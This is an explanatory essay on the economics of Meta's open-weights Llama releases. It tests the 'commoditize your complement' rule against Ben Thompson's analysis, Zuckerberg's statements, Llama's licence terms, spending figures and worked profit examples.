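# "Commoditize your complement" as an explanation of Meta's open AI models

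## Spolsky's and Gwern's case for making complements cheap

Llama is a family of large language models, the type of AI system that runs chatbots and writes text and code. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, spent heavily to develop Llama and then let outsiders download it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Meta's main rivals in AI, kept their leading models on their own servers and charged for their use.

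Meta released the weights of its Llama models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines and train it further for a particular job. This is called an "open weights" release. It need not include the training data or code, and the licence may restrict what people do with the model. A company can instead keep the weights private and have customers pay for access by subscription or through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model. Some companies combine the two approaches. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, treat openness as a matter of degree and note that Alibaba releases the weights of its Qwen models and also sells companies hosting for them. Meta kept Llama's weights widely available through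 2025 and released a closed model in April 2026.

This seems an odd way to run a business, since Meta paid to develop the models and then gave everyone, including competitors, something other firms charge for. Analysts of business strategy often explain it with the rule "commoditize your complement." Joel Spolsky, a former product manager at Microsoft, stated the rule in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his website about why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern later extended it in *Laws of Tech* into a general account of how technology companies fight over profits.

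### Spolsky's argument

Spolsky starts by distinguishing substitutes from complements. A substitute is a product people buy instead of another. When beef gets more expensive, for example, people eat more chicken. A complement is a product people buy along with another. Cheaper flights to Miami bring more visitors, which raises demand for hotel rooms and lets hotels charge more. Hotel owners therefore want air fares to be as low as possible.

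Spolsky defines the commodity price as the lowest price sellers can sustain when many competitors offer goods that buyers cannot tell apart. No seller can charge much above cost, because customers will buy from a competitor. Commoditizing a product means creating these conditions in its market. Spolsky writes, "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Doing so raises demand for the company's own product and the price it can charge.

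Spolsky defines price as everything the buyer gives up, including the time it takes to install a product and retrain the staff. He stresses this in response to enthusiasts who thought economics didn't apply to free software. Open weights may likewise be free to download, but running a large model takes expensive chips and people who know how to use them.

Spolsky's two clearest cases come from the personal computer. In the first, IBM wanted to make add-ins cheaper, so it built its PC from off-the-shelf parts and published a manual that described how they connected. Many manufacturers began making memory cards, hard drives and graphics cards for it, and the lower prices made the PC more attractive. In the second, IBM lost out to Microsoft, which licensed the operating system PC-DOS to IBM but kept the right to sell it to others. Microsoft sold the same system to Compaq and hundreds of other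 firms that had cloned the PC with the help of IBM's manual. PCs became interchangeable and their makers' margins shrank, while each new machine still needed an operating system.

By 2002 IBM was spending millions on open-source software, meaning programs whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. Spolsky argued that IBM did this because it was becoming a consulting company, and consulting is a complement of the software that large businesses run. Cheaper software would let IBM sell more consulting. Of all his cases, this one looks most like the usual story about Llama, in which a large company pays to develop something, gives it away, and expects to earn the money back on a different product.

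### How much a free complement is worth

The gain depends heavily on who was selling the complement before. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Hal Varian (2001) traces the analysis to the French economist Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 imagined one monopolist in copper and another in zinc, both selling to makers of brass. Brass makers need both metals, so their demand depends on the sum of the two prices. If the copper firm cuts its price, they buy more zinc too, but the extra profit on the zinc goes to the zinc firm, so the copper firm has too little reason to cut. The same is true of the zinc firm, and both metals end up costing more than they would if one company sold both.

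As an illustration not based on Meta's accounts, suppose that two products cost nothing to make, that each has a single seller, and that people want them only as a pair. At prices p1 and p2, people buy Q = 100 − p1 − p2 pairs. The first firm earns p1 × (100 − p1 − p2), which is largest when p1 = (100 − p2)/2. The second firm likewise earns the most when p2 = (100 − p1)/2, and both conditions hold only when each firm charges about 33.3.

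| Situation | p1 | p2 | Pairs sold | First firm's profit | Profit on the second product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate monopolists | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Second product cheap | 45 | 10 | 45 | 2,025 | 450 |
| Second product free | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |

If the second product becomes free, the first firm raises its price to 50 and its profit rises from about 1,111 to 2,500 per period. It would therefore pay up to about 1,389 per period to make the second product free. As the middle row shows, the firm gets most of the benefit well before the second product's price reaches zero.

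Of that 1,389, about 1,111 is profit that the second firm used to make, and 278 is new profit from higher sales. Four fifths of the gain therefore comes from the other seller rather than from the growth in demand that Spolsky emphasizes. A company whose complement already sells for close to the commodity price has little to gain from making it free.

The result depends on two assumptions. The products must be strict complements, because the first firm loses sales if some buyers use the free product instead of its own. The first firm must also keep its market power. If competitors enter its market, its price falls towards cost too, and the 2,500 disappears. Even when both assumptions hold, the firm loses money if it spends more than 1,389 to make its complement cheap.

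Commoditizing a complement, which means increasing competition in its market, is also only one of the methods on Varian's list. A firm can also buy the complement's maker, share revenue with it, agree with it on mutual price cuts, or help it lower its costs. In the lecture slides *Innovation, Components, and Complements*, Varian (2003) suggests, among other tactics, that a firm enter the complement's industry itself to increase competition. A social media company that trains a language model and gives it away would be doing roughly that.

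### Sun, Netscape and the limits of the rule

Spolsky's rule had already appeared in Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's *Information Rules* (1998), a bestselling book on the economics of information businesses. Spolsky does not cite the book, but Gwern thinks he probably took the rule from it. Shapiro and Varian write that Intel and Microsoft each succeeded by commoditizing complementary products "without eroding the value of its own core strengths." To sell more microprocessors, Intel started making chipsets and motherboards and helped create fierce competition in video cards, sound cards and hard drives. Each company wanted several suppliers for the other's part of the machine and no strong rival for its own.

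Sun Microsystems failed to protect its own product. It made its money on computers, so it made sense for Sun to support free software. But Sun also developed Java, a system for writing programs that run on any make of computer, which left customers who used it little reason to pay extra for a Sun. Spolsky blamed this on the company's loathing of Microsoft and asked Sun, "when the music stops, where are you going to sit down?" Gwern notes that Oracle bought what was left of the company in 2009.

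A low price is also not enough to make a product a commodity. Spolsky could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it would work, but he could not bring himself to switch web browsers because he was used to one keyboard shortcut. Language models may be closer to browsers than to hard drives. Xu and colleagues assume in their economic model that a company adapting an AI model for its own product learns that model's strengths and failures, and that some of this knowledge is useless with a different one. They do not measure this effect, but it is plausible. To the extent that it holds, free weights push prices down without making models fully interchangeable.

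Of his examples, Spolsky is least confident about Netscape. He argues that the company gave away its web browser to sell server software, and later released the browser's code to get a commodity browser at a lower development cost. But Microsoft's browser was already free, so there was no price left to cut. Spolsky replies that Netscape had to prevent a Microsoft monopoly even in free browsers, since Microsoft could have charged for browsing in some other way, such as by raising the price of Windows. Netscape's browser was also not free for everyone, according to Jon Mittelhauser, a Netscape co-founder whom Gwern quotes. He recalled that commercial users had to pay for it and that it brought in a fair amount of revenue until Microsoft undercut it.

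Spolsky then admits that his argument about Netscape is "even more shaky" because its managers probably did not know what they were doing. More likely, they went along with their developers, who were "hackers, not economists" and accidentally hit on a plan that suited the company. This is a bigger concession than he makes it sound. If a release can fit the rule when nobody at the company had the rule in mind, a good fit is weak evidence of motive, at Netscape or at Meta. It would be stronger evidence if a company changed its behaviour when its commercial interest changed.

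### Gwern's layers

Spolsky mostly reasons about pairs of products, while Gwern considers products with many layers. A smartphone, for example, needs a radio, an operating system, apps, and websites worth visiting, and none of these is enough by itself. The buyer pays for the whole. The total cannot exceed what the phone is worth to its user, and no supplier can sell below cost for long. Within those loose limits, bargaining power determines how the suppliers divide the money. A firm is in the best position when it dominates one layer and every other layer is made up of many small, poor firms.

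A company could also get the same result by owning every layer, but this vertical integration takes a great deal of capital, may run into antitrust law, and leaves the company open to more nimble specialists at every level. Gwern argues that commoditizing is cheaper because a company can take on one layer at a time, often for no more than the cost of releasing some intellectual property. In the example above, if the first firm bought the second, it would also collect 2,500 per period, but the second firm's owners would want at least 1,111 of that, so commoditizing is better whenever it costs less than 1,111. It is much less obvious that commoditizing is the cheaper option for AI than for the fonts and network protocols Gwern has in mind, because a leading language model is a very expensive thing to give away.

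Gwern also adds a defensive motive, in which a company may fund a free version of some layer just to stop anyone else from controlling it. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC funded the X Window System, free graphics software for Unix workstations, because it feared that Sun's rival system would become the standard. Facebook did something similar with maps after Google Maps, the dominant service, raised its prices sharply. It contributed to the free OpenStreetMap, bought the street-imagery company Mapillary in 2020 and released Mapillary's data for free commercial use. In 2022 it joined Microsoft, Amazon and TomTom in a shared project, Overture Maps. Defence is an attractive explanation of Llama, but it is hard to test because the evidence that the policy worked would be the absence of a monopoly.

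Commoditizing a complement is easy to confuse with undercutting a competitor. *Information Complements, Substitutes, and Strategic Product Design* (2000), an early formal model of free products, distinguishes free complements, which can raise a firm's own profits, from free substitutes, which can lower its competitors' profits. Llama could have both effects, as a complement to Meta's apps and a substitute for the models OpenAI sells, so a fall in the price of model access would be consistent with either purpose.

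Gwern also sees a drawback when the strategy succeeds. Firms in a layer without profits cannot pay for research, so the dominant company may have to support them, as Apple has done by lending large sums to its hardware suppliers. The strategy also does not commit a company to staying open. In 2000 Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons, released the game's core rules under an open licence so that other publishers would build on them and sell more of its rulebooks. This worked very well, but in November 2022, with the game more popular than ever, the company tried to bring in a more restrictive licence. It backed down only after other publishers threatened to leave and to fight it in court.

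### Who releases AI models

Gwern applies the argument to AI by separating companies according to what they sell. Google and Facebook sell advertising and Nvidia sells chips, and all three have released large amounts of data, code and trained models, including Facebook's Llama and PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. Companies that sell model access release less. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) draws a similar contrast between OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, and Meta, for which advanced AI may be a tool for other goals.

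Gwern observes that OpenAI stopped releasing models once it began selling access to GPT-3, one of its early language models. A notable exception was Whisper, which transcribes and translates speech and which OpenAI gave away. Speech recognition made money for other companies but not for OpenAI. Whisper was a complement to the text models OpenAI charged for, because free transcription let people talk to them.

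Gwern's pattern now holds only in a weaker form. In August 2025 OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger one performs close to o4-mini, a model OpenAI was selling at the time. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had explained that spring, in a statement Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that some customers wanted to adapt models themselves, run them on their own premises or keep full control of their data. A company that sells model access can therefore have reason to openly release something close to its paid product, though OpenAI still kept its flagship models closed.

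Gwern cites Stability AI as a warning. The company paid for the development of Stable Diffusion, a family of image-generation models, and released the weights. It hoped to earn money from hosting the models and tuning them for customers, but by Gwern's account few customers were interested. Specialised competitors such as NovelAI, cheap cloud hosts and hobbyists benefited instead. Midjourney, OpenAI and Adobe kept their image models closed and did good business with them. Gwern does not try to rule out other reasons for Stability's failure, but the economics were poor from the start because anyone with the weights could offer the same hosting. Stability had commoditized its own product and had no protected complement from which to profit.

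Google earns most of its revenue from advertising in search. Better AI improves search, so AI is a complement, in Gwern's words, "right up until it's a substitute." If a model has memorised the facts people search for, or reads the results and summarises them without the advertisements, Google has nobody to show the advertisements to. By releasing such a model, Google would undercut its own business, as Sun did with Java. Microsoft had hardly any profit in search to lose, so for Microsoft the same model was a cheap complement to its cloud and office software. Meta depends on advertising as much as Google does, but its advertisements appear beside posts and videos rather than answers to questions, so a good chatbot competes with it less directly.

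## Why Ben Thompson thought open models served Meta

Ben Thompson writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter about the business strategy of technology companies. In a Stratechery Update of May 2023, two months before Meta released Llama 2, he argued that Meta could gain by giving models away. He developed the argument in *Meta and Open* in April 2024, a week after Llama 3 came out. Thompson starts with what he thinks Meta competes for, people's time and attention, whereas Gwern sorts AI companies by what they sell.

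### From attention to free models

People can use Instagram, TikTok and YouTube on the same day without paying for any of them, so one service can gain a user without another losing one. In a chart Thompson reproduces, the shares of people using each service add up to 372%. But the services still compete for people's time, because Meta cannot show someone an ad while that person is watching TikTok.

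Thompson then asks why Meta holds so much attention. Facebook long thought its strength was connecting friends. Copying Snapchat's Stories feature into Instagram stopped Snapchat's growth, which seemed to confirm this. TikTok then grew quickly by showing people videos from strangers, and Instagram had to copy that too. Thompson concludes that Meta's real advantage is the amount of attention it commands, and that it hardly matters that it first won that attention through friendships.

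Thompson saw Meta's apps as a place where users post and look at what others have posted, and where advertisers pay to appear alongside. Meta therefore has little reason to care how people make their posts or whose software they use. If good tools for making content become cheap and common, people will make more of it, and Thompson thought Meta's apps were the obvious place to publish it. He wrote that Meta's business depends "simply on the world having a lot of" models, whereas a company that sells model access needs customers to prefer its own.

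Thompson also thought Meta could fix what was wrong with the open models of the time. In May 2023 an alleged internal Google memo circulated, claiming that open models were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. Thompson thought this was overstated, partly because ChatGPT owed much of its appeal to reinforcement learning from human feedback, an expensive process in which people's ratings of answers help train the model. Meta could afford it and did not have to earn the money back by charging for the model.

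Thompson later described the Update as a prediction of Llama 2, though it was more tentative. Meta had licensed the first LLaMA only for non-commercial research, and somebody had leaked the weights. Meta's four most recent AI releases had four different licences, which Thompson took as a sign that the company saw an opportunity but did not yet know how to use it. He described what would follow if Meta opened its models, and he suspected that it was holding back because Apple, whose devices had the chips to run them, would benefit most. In July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. Thompson's argument counts for more than an explanation made afterwards because he reasoned from Meta's incentives before the release.

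Thompson does not cite Spolsky, and neither piece contains the phrase "commoditize your complement." He writes of "making models into a commodity" and, in the Update, of Apple and Meta as complementary businesses. Others have made the connection. *Commodity Complementation*, from the You On AI Field Guide, presents his analysis of Llama as an extension of Spolsky's framework. The phrase describes only part of what he wrote, because *Meta and Open* gives several different reasons for Meta to want open models.

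### Cheaper content

The canvas argument is the one that fits Spolsky's rule. People use a tool to make a picture or a post and then need somewhere to show it, so a cheaper tool should raise demand for the place. Users pay Meta nothing, so it earns money indirectly, by selling more advertising when better posts keep people in the app longer. Thompson used the same reasoning to play down the problem of helping Apple. If iPhones could run Meta's models, people would use the models inside Facebook and Instagram, and most of the results would appear there.

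The weak point in Thompson's argument is the assumption that Meta would get the extra content and the attention that goes with it. People can use the same tools to make content for TikTok and YouTube. Thompson himself starts from the premise that the day has only 24 hours, so more content helps Meta only if people take time away from its competitors or from something else. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, from spring 2025, Zuckerberg said he expected AI to raise productivity, so that people would work less and spend more time on entertainment and culture, much of it in feeds of AI-generated material. Perhaps they will, but some of that time may go to chatbots, a risk Thompson acknowledged that June in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*.

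Llama was also an odd model for the purpose, because the version Thompson was explaining in April 2024 handled text, while Instagram consists mostly of pictures and video. His argument fits image and video generators better. It also doesn't strictly require open weights, since Meta could put a free, closed image generator inside Instagram and get the posts without helping TikTok. But releasing the weights lets outside developers build tools Meta would not have thought of.

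### Cheaper computing

Thompson's preferred analogy for Llama is the Open Compute Project. In the 2000s Google worked out how to run huge data centres on cheap, standard hardware. Facebook was too small in 2011 to match this, so it published its own designs for others to use. Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024 that the industry standardized on Facebook's designs, suppliers made the equipment in larger volumes, prices fell, and the company saved billions of dollars.

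Zuckerberg hoped for something similar from Llama. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, and possibly $100 billion or more. He said that if outsiders found ways to run the models 10% more efficiently, Meta would save billions or tens of billions, which on $100 billion of spending would be $10 billion. The 10% was an illustration, and it overstates the savings from openness because Meta's own engineers would presumably have found some of the same improvements. If they would have found eight of the ten percentage points, releasing the weights would save Meta $2 billion.

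Meta would save money because something it uses to run its business gets cheaper, which isn't a complement effect in Spolsky's sense. It would save that money even if nobody spent an extra minute on Instagram. The comparison with servers is also loose. Server prices fell because factories were making more of the same thing, whereas copying a model's weights already costs almost nothing, so the savings on Llama would have to come from better software for running it or from chips designed around it.

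There is some evidence that outsiders responded. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) combined publication records with data from the code-sharing site GitHub and found a significant increase in research activity among people working on language models after LLaMA's release. It did not measure how much of this work reached Meta. Llama was less successful as a common standard. Zuckerberg told Stratechery in 2025 that companies he had expected to adopt Llama and save money had started building their own models instead.

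### Independence from suppliers

Zuckerberg spoke with more feeling about Apple. He complained to Patel that Apple and Google took a share of Meta's revenue on phones, and said he was more bothered that Apple had repeatedly stopped Meta from launching features. A handful of companies with closed models might one day have the same power over anyone who built on their APIs. He said it was worth building a model to make sure Meta was never in that position.

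According to Zuckerberg, games and other apps running inside Facebook made up about 20% of its business when it went public in 2012, and Apple's rules left that business little future on phones. Thompson argued in 2013 that this was good for Facebook, because an app that fills the whole screen is an excellent place for advertising. But in *Meta and Open* he pointed to Apple's later restrictions on tracking users as a reminder that depending on Apple can hurt the company.

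This is a persuasive argument for building a model, but a much weaker one for releasing it. A closed Llama would protect Meta from OpenAI's terms just as well if it were good enough. Openness adds a kind of insurance. If many developers use and improve open models, Meta is more likely to have an acceptable alternative should its own research fall behind. That resembles the defensive motive Gwern describes at DEC. The insurance would be worth something even if cheap models didn't increase the use of Meta's apps, so it isn't strictly a complement effect either.

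### Denying profits to rivals

Thompson's other analogy is Android, Google's free operating system for phones. He quotes the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, who wrote in Above the Crowd's *The Freight Train That Is Android* (2011) that Google did not intend to profit from Android itself. Gurley described it as a moat protecting Google's search business. Any product between Google and its users could send their searches elsewhere, as Verizon had done when it made Microsoft's Bing the default on BlackBerry phones. Google therefore gave Android away and shared app-store revenue with the phone makers and carriers that used it. Gurley compared selling a rival system to selling Fords if General Motors paid people to take Chevrolets.

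Thompson thinks Android paid for itself by protecting Google's search business. Google was paying Apple around $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on about 30% of the world's smartphones, and he thinks it would have paid far more without Android.

A phone's operating system is a complement to search, so Android fits Spolsky's rule, and it also damaged BlackBerry. With Llama, it is easier to distinguish helping a company's own product from hurting a rival. When a developer downloads Llama instead of paying OpenAI, OpenAI loses the sale, but Meta gains only if a weaker OpenAI is good for Meta, for instance because a strong one would have drawn people away from Meta's apps. Thompson seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote that Meta would reach its goals "as long as a closed model doesn't win."

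Soon after Llama 2 came out, Matt Rickard had listed weakening competitors and promoting a complement as separate motives in *Why Did Meta Open-Source Llama 2?*, and asked what Meta's complement would be. His candidates were AI features in Meta's apps, its PyTorch software, specially designed chips and a future paid service, among others. Only the first is close to Thompson's canvas. People who agree that Meta was commoditizing its complement may therefore have different complements in mind.

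Llama differs from Android in two more ways. An Android phone usually came with Google search, so each free copy brought Google some business, whereas a downloaded copy of Llama does not bring anyone to Instagram. Gurley's argument also relied on another copy of a program costing nothing to supply. Running a language model costs money even when the weights are free, so OpenAI can still compete by running its models cheaply and well. In his 2023 Update, Thompson mentions a similar argument by Nathan Labenz, who thought OpenAI was cutting its prices so fast that open alternatives would have little economic opportunity.

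### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He repeated the points about Apple and Open Compute and added that AI was so competitive that releasing any one model would not give away a massive advantage. He also argued that openness did not undercut Meta as it would a closed provider, because Meta's business was not selling access to models.

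That last argument removes an objection to releasing Llama without supplying a reason to do it. Suppose the release brings Meta a benefit B, costs it revenue R that it could have earned by selling access, and costs it H by helping competitors. It is better to release the model than to keep it closed if

B > R + H.

Even if R is zero, B has to be larger than H. A bakery that doesn't sell its recipes loses no recipe sales by publishing them, but it may lose customers to the bakery next door, and it needs a reason to make the effort.

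R also includes revenue Meta could have earned, so choosing not to earn it did not make R zero. Zuckerberg gave a better reason to think R was small in his 2025 Stratechery interview. He said Meta had always made more from an additional AI chip by using it to improve recommendations or advertising than it could have by selling access to models. Even when Meta launched an API for Llama that spring, it planned to charge roughly what the service cost. It had not given up on access revenue entirely, since Zuckerberg had told Patel a year earlier that large cloud companies reselling Llama should share some of the proceeds.

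The inequality leaves out the cost of training because Meta would have paid it anyway. In the same interview, Thompson asked Zuckerberg what the economic payoff of opening Llama was, and Zuckerberg replied that the decision was "downstream from the decision to build it." This helps Thompson's case, since even a modest benefit can justify giving away something Meta already has. But it also means that Meta spent billions on training for reasons other than the benefits of openness. Zuckerberg's business case, which he gave next, was better advertising, more engaging feeds, AI agents that answer customers' messages for businesses, and new products such as the Meta AI assistant, all of which Meta could pursue with a closed model.

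M.G. Siegler, in *Mark Zuckerberg's "Thoughts on Open Source AI"*, thought Open Compute was the better argument for openness, but he also pointed out that Zuckerberg never explained in the letter how Meta would make money from AI. He suspected that Zuckerberg did not yet know.

Habibi offers one explanation of where B might come from. In his model, a company that releases its weights gives up licensing income now, but its technology improves faster because outsiders work on it too. A small company has few products that could use the improvements, so it prefers the income. A company that owns nearly all the possible uses can do the research itself and gains little from outsiders. Release makes most sense for companies between these extremes, and he thinks even the largest technology companies may be among them, because language models have so many uses. This is an argument for sharing research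 costs, and it would hold even if no complement became cheaper.

Zuckerberg told Patel that the commercial case for open models would be trickier if the model became "more of the product itself," because "You are commoditizing yourself then a lot." He did not think Meta was in that position in April 2024. Thompson quotes at length from this part of the interview but leaves out the remark about Meta commoditizing itself.

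Thompson also leaves out Zuckerberg's arguments from principle. Zuckerberg told Patel that he was "philosophically so pro open source" because AI concentrated in one institution could be as dangerous as AI in everybody's hands. In the letter he added that startups, universities and small businesses would lose out if all models were closed, that anyone could test an open model for safety, and that closing American models would not keep them from China. *Meta and Open* appeared three months before the letter, but Thompson already had the interview when he concluded that Meta was "not taking some sort of philosophical stand" and would be open wherever openness made its investments go further or hurt a competitor.

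Thompson's conclusion is too strong as a claim about what Zuckerberg believes. People can hold a principle that also suits their business, and the two are hard to separate in the letter, where the reason Zuckerberg calls philosophical comes directly after his complaint about Apple. But the conclusion fits well with what Meta had committed itself to. Zuckerberg told Patel that he had not promised to release everything and would stop if a model became too dangerous. When Patel asked whether he would give away a completely safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop, Zuckerberg said, "As long as it's helping us then yeah."

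## What giving models away costs Meta

The full cost of training Meta's models is a cost of openness only if Meta built them in order to release them. If it would have trained them anyway, the only costs of openness are the lost sales and the help to competitors. This distinction matters because critics of the open models often point to the billions of dollars Meta spent on AI.

Zuckerberg's "downstream" remark implies that Meta would have trained Llama anyway. In the same 2025 Stratechery interview, he said Meta designed the models mainly for its own products and would leave it to others to build some of what outside developers wanted. He had an obvious interest in telling investors this, but the closed model of April 2026 supports him, because it shows that Meta was willing to pay for training without giving the model away.

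Some training spending could still count as a cost of giving models away. An example would be if Meta spent an extra $200 million on a version that only outsiders wanted.

Meta's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is much larger but is a poor measure of what openness costs. Meta reported $34.91 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and expected $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives $19.4 billion for the same quarter a year earlier.

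Meta would need nearly all of this equipment even if it never released another model. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said a significant portion of its computing would go towards training models, improving the existing business, and running AI agents and other new products. Spending also rose when Meta closed its leading model. Meta (2026) reported $31.08 billion for the second quarter, which began that April, up from about $19.8 billion in the first, calculated from its half-year figures. Meta must have planned the increase well before then, so closing the model did not cause it, but the money clearly wasn't for releasing open models.

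### A break-even example

Zuckerberg hoped more efficient models might save Meta $10 billion. Suppose they do, and that openness causes a tenth of the saving. The tenth is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real share. Openness is then worth $1 billion to Meta. If Meta would have trained the model anyway, releasing it pays as long as the lost profit on sales and the damage from helping competitors total less than $1 billion.

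The table also shows what happens if Meta trains the model only to release it, assuming training costs $3 billion.

| Assumed share of the saving caused by openness | Benefit | Largest affordable loss if Meta would train anyway | Largest affordable loss if Meta trains only to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | $1 billion | $1 billion | None; Meta is already $2 billion short |
| Three tenths | $3 billion | $3 billion | Zero |
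| Half | $5 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |

These figures leave out any other benefit, such as more content for Instagram, so they are somewhat hard on openness.

The $1 billion benefit should be compared with lost profit rather than lost revenue. If Meta could have sold $4 billion of model access and kept a quarter of it as profit, it would break even, before counting any help to competitors. There is no public estimate of what it could have sold. The nearest figure comes from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright lawsuit over Meta's use of pirated books for training. *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes unsealed briefs according to which Meta estimated in June 2024 that generative AI would bring in more than $2 billion of revenue in 2025. That is not an estimate of sales of model access, but it suggests that a $1 billion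 benefit would have been large compared with the AI business Meta expected to have at the time.

The lost profit is even smaller, at least while chips are scarce, because, as Zuckerberg pointed out, AI chips earned Meta more in advertising than they would from model access. But this doesn't apply to licence fees from companies that run Llama on their own chips. The argument had also weakened by July 2026, when Zuckerberg said on the earnings call that Meta was getting many offers for its computing capacity at well above what it had paid, and that he expected to build a large business serving big customers.

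### No cloud business to recover the money

In *Why Buy the Llama When You Can Get the Model For Free?*, Siegler compared Meta with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Those companies could tell investors that AI would increase their sales, whereas Meta sold neither models nor the cloud services to run them on. Siegler accepted that opening its models could lower Meta's costs and put pressure on its rivals' prices if Llama roughly kept up with their models, but he still found the financial case unclear.

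Gruber (2025) quotes at length a report in The Information, a technology news site, that Meta had asked other companies to help pay for training Llama. Meta held its most serious talks with Amazon and Microsoft, and also approached Databricks, IBM, Oracle and at least one Middle Eastern investor. It mainly wanted money, though it would also take servers. In return it discussed telling partners more about how it trained the model, or promoting their services, perhaps by sending an executive to speak at their conferences. Gruber thought this was a terrible offer. Two of the people briefed on the talks said that Meta was worried about rising costs.

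GuruFocus' *Meta Platforms (META) Seeks Partner for Llama Language Model Costs* (2025), a short summary of the news, adds that some companies hesitated to invest in something Meta planned to give away. A company that expects to get Llama anyway would rather let someone else pay for it. With a closed model, Meta could have offered its partners exclusive access in return for their money. These lost contributions are a cost of openness, in addition to any lost sales to customers.

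Zuckerberg confirmed the talks to Thompson later that month and said that "so far it hasn't come together." He was budgeting for Meta to pay the full cost and regarded any contribution as a bonus, so the request for money does not show that Meta would have stopped training without it. In a Stratechery article that June, Thompson suggested that Microsoft consider helping to fund Llama so that it would depend less on OpenAI.

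The best reply to Siegler is that Meta can earn money from a model without selling it. Xinhua reports advertising revenue of $63.06 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so an improvement that raised it by 1% would bring in about $630 million a quarter. Zuckerberg also told Thompson that two or three big successes among Meta's planned AI businesses would be enough, even with the cost of training. But Meta could earn money in these ways without releasing the model's weights.

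In July 2024, Evan Armstrong wrote in Every's *Can Anyone Compete With Meta's New AI Model?* that he worried about developers who relied on Llama, because he doubted that Meta would keep funding free models for long unless they clearly raised its revenue.

### Free use by hosts and competitors

Anyone can download Llama, but the largest companies need Meta's permission to use it. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* applies this rule to any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model came out. The count includes the products of affiliated companies, whether or not they use Llama. A startup that passes 700 million users after the release can keep using that version. The threshold began with Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) noted that the Llama 2 licence also barred people from using the model to improve other large language models.

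Large cloud companies can therefore host Llama, but those above the threshold have to negotiate. Another filing in the *Kadrey* case, from March 2025, showed that Meta received a percentage of the revenue of companies that hosted Llama. The filing did not name the companies, according to The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*, but Meta's published list of hosts included Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS. So Meta made some money when other companies sold access to Llama, although selling model access was not its main business.

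A smaller host such as Groq, which runs open models on chips it designed, costs Meta very little. Groq pays for the electricity and the machines, and Meta loses money only if Groq's customers would otherwise have paid Meta. Zuckerberg told Thompson that he wanted many such companies.

Meta could not control how well other hosts ran its models. Zuckerberg said that bugs in hosts' software had spoiled many people's first tests of Llama 4. Developers had also complained since Llama 3 that they couldn't tell which hosts were taking shortcuts, such as storing the weights less precisely to save computing power. Meta announced the Llama API in April 2025 partly to offer a plain version that worked as intended and that developers could use by changing one web address in software written for OpenAI's API.

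Thompson pointed out that a service sold at about cost could attract many customers. Zuckerberg replied that specialized hosts should be able to offer something better, and admitted that Meta had not thought much about what it would do if one customer became very large. He expected the API to use only a very small part of Meta's computing capacity.

The licence is less useful against competitors who learn from Llama without running it. Armstrong thought Meta's research paper on Llama 3 was more detailed than anything AI researchers had seen in years and would help other companies build their own models faster and more cheaply. The paper may be the most valuable help Meta gave its rivals, but Meta could have released the weights with a much vaguer one.

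Restrictions also make a model less attractive to the people Meta wants to use it. Willison (2025) wrote in April that Llama's "janky license" was becoming much more of a liability because Llama now had serious open competitors in Google's Gemma 3, Mistral's latest models, and DeepSeek and Qwen from China. He thought the licence was just restrictive enough to make some developers choose a competitor.

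Few developers will ever have 700 million users, but other terms affect many more of them. Anyone who passes Llama 4 on must include an attribution notice. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also denies people and companies based in the European Union the rights to any Llama 4 model that handles images as well as text, though they may use other companies' products that contain one. Zuckerberg had told Thompson that developers liked open models because they could use them however they wanted and nobody could take them away, but these restrictions make that harder for Meta to promise.

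Stricter licence terms for Llama protect Meta's revenue and limit the help it gives competitors, but the efficiency savings depend on outsiders using and improving Llama. If the terms drive them to Qwen, Meta still bears some of the costs of openness and gets less in return.

### Other companies' open models

The competition that worried Willison could also let Meta leave others to pay for cheap models. If DeepSeek and Alibaba are already making models cheap, Meta does not need to. In the earlier example of two products sold as a pair, making the second product free was worth 1,389 to the first firm if a monopolist had been selling it. If other suppliers have already brought its price down to 10, making it free is worth only 475.

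Llama may have encouraged these other releases. Thompson told Zuckerberg that Llama had "opened up the floodgates" for open models by overcoming the industry's reluctance to release them. If he is right, Meta's early Llama releases helped bring about the low prices that followed. But Meta has little reason to pay for another release now that so many companies are making their own open models.

A better reply is Zuckerberg's point to Thompson that the more developers use Llama, the more work Nvidia does to make it run well on its chips, which lowers Meta's own costs. If developers all moved to Qwen, Nvidia would presumably concentrate on Qwen, and Meta would get the full benefit only if it used Qwen or built a very similar model. This advantage shrinks as more of Nvidia's work carries over from one model to another, and if most of it does, Meta can save money without releasing anything.

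He also said that AI companies were starting to specialize and that Meta's needs were different enough to justify having its own model tuned for them, though not necessarily an open one.

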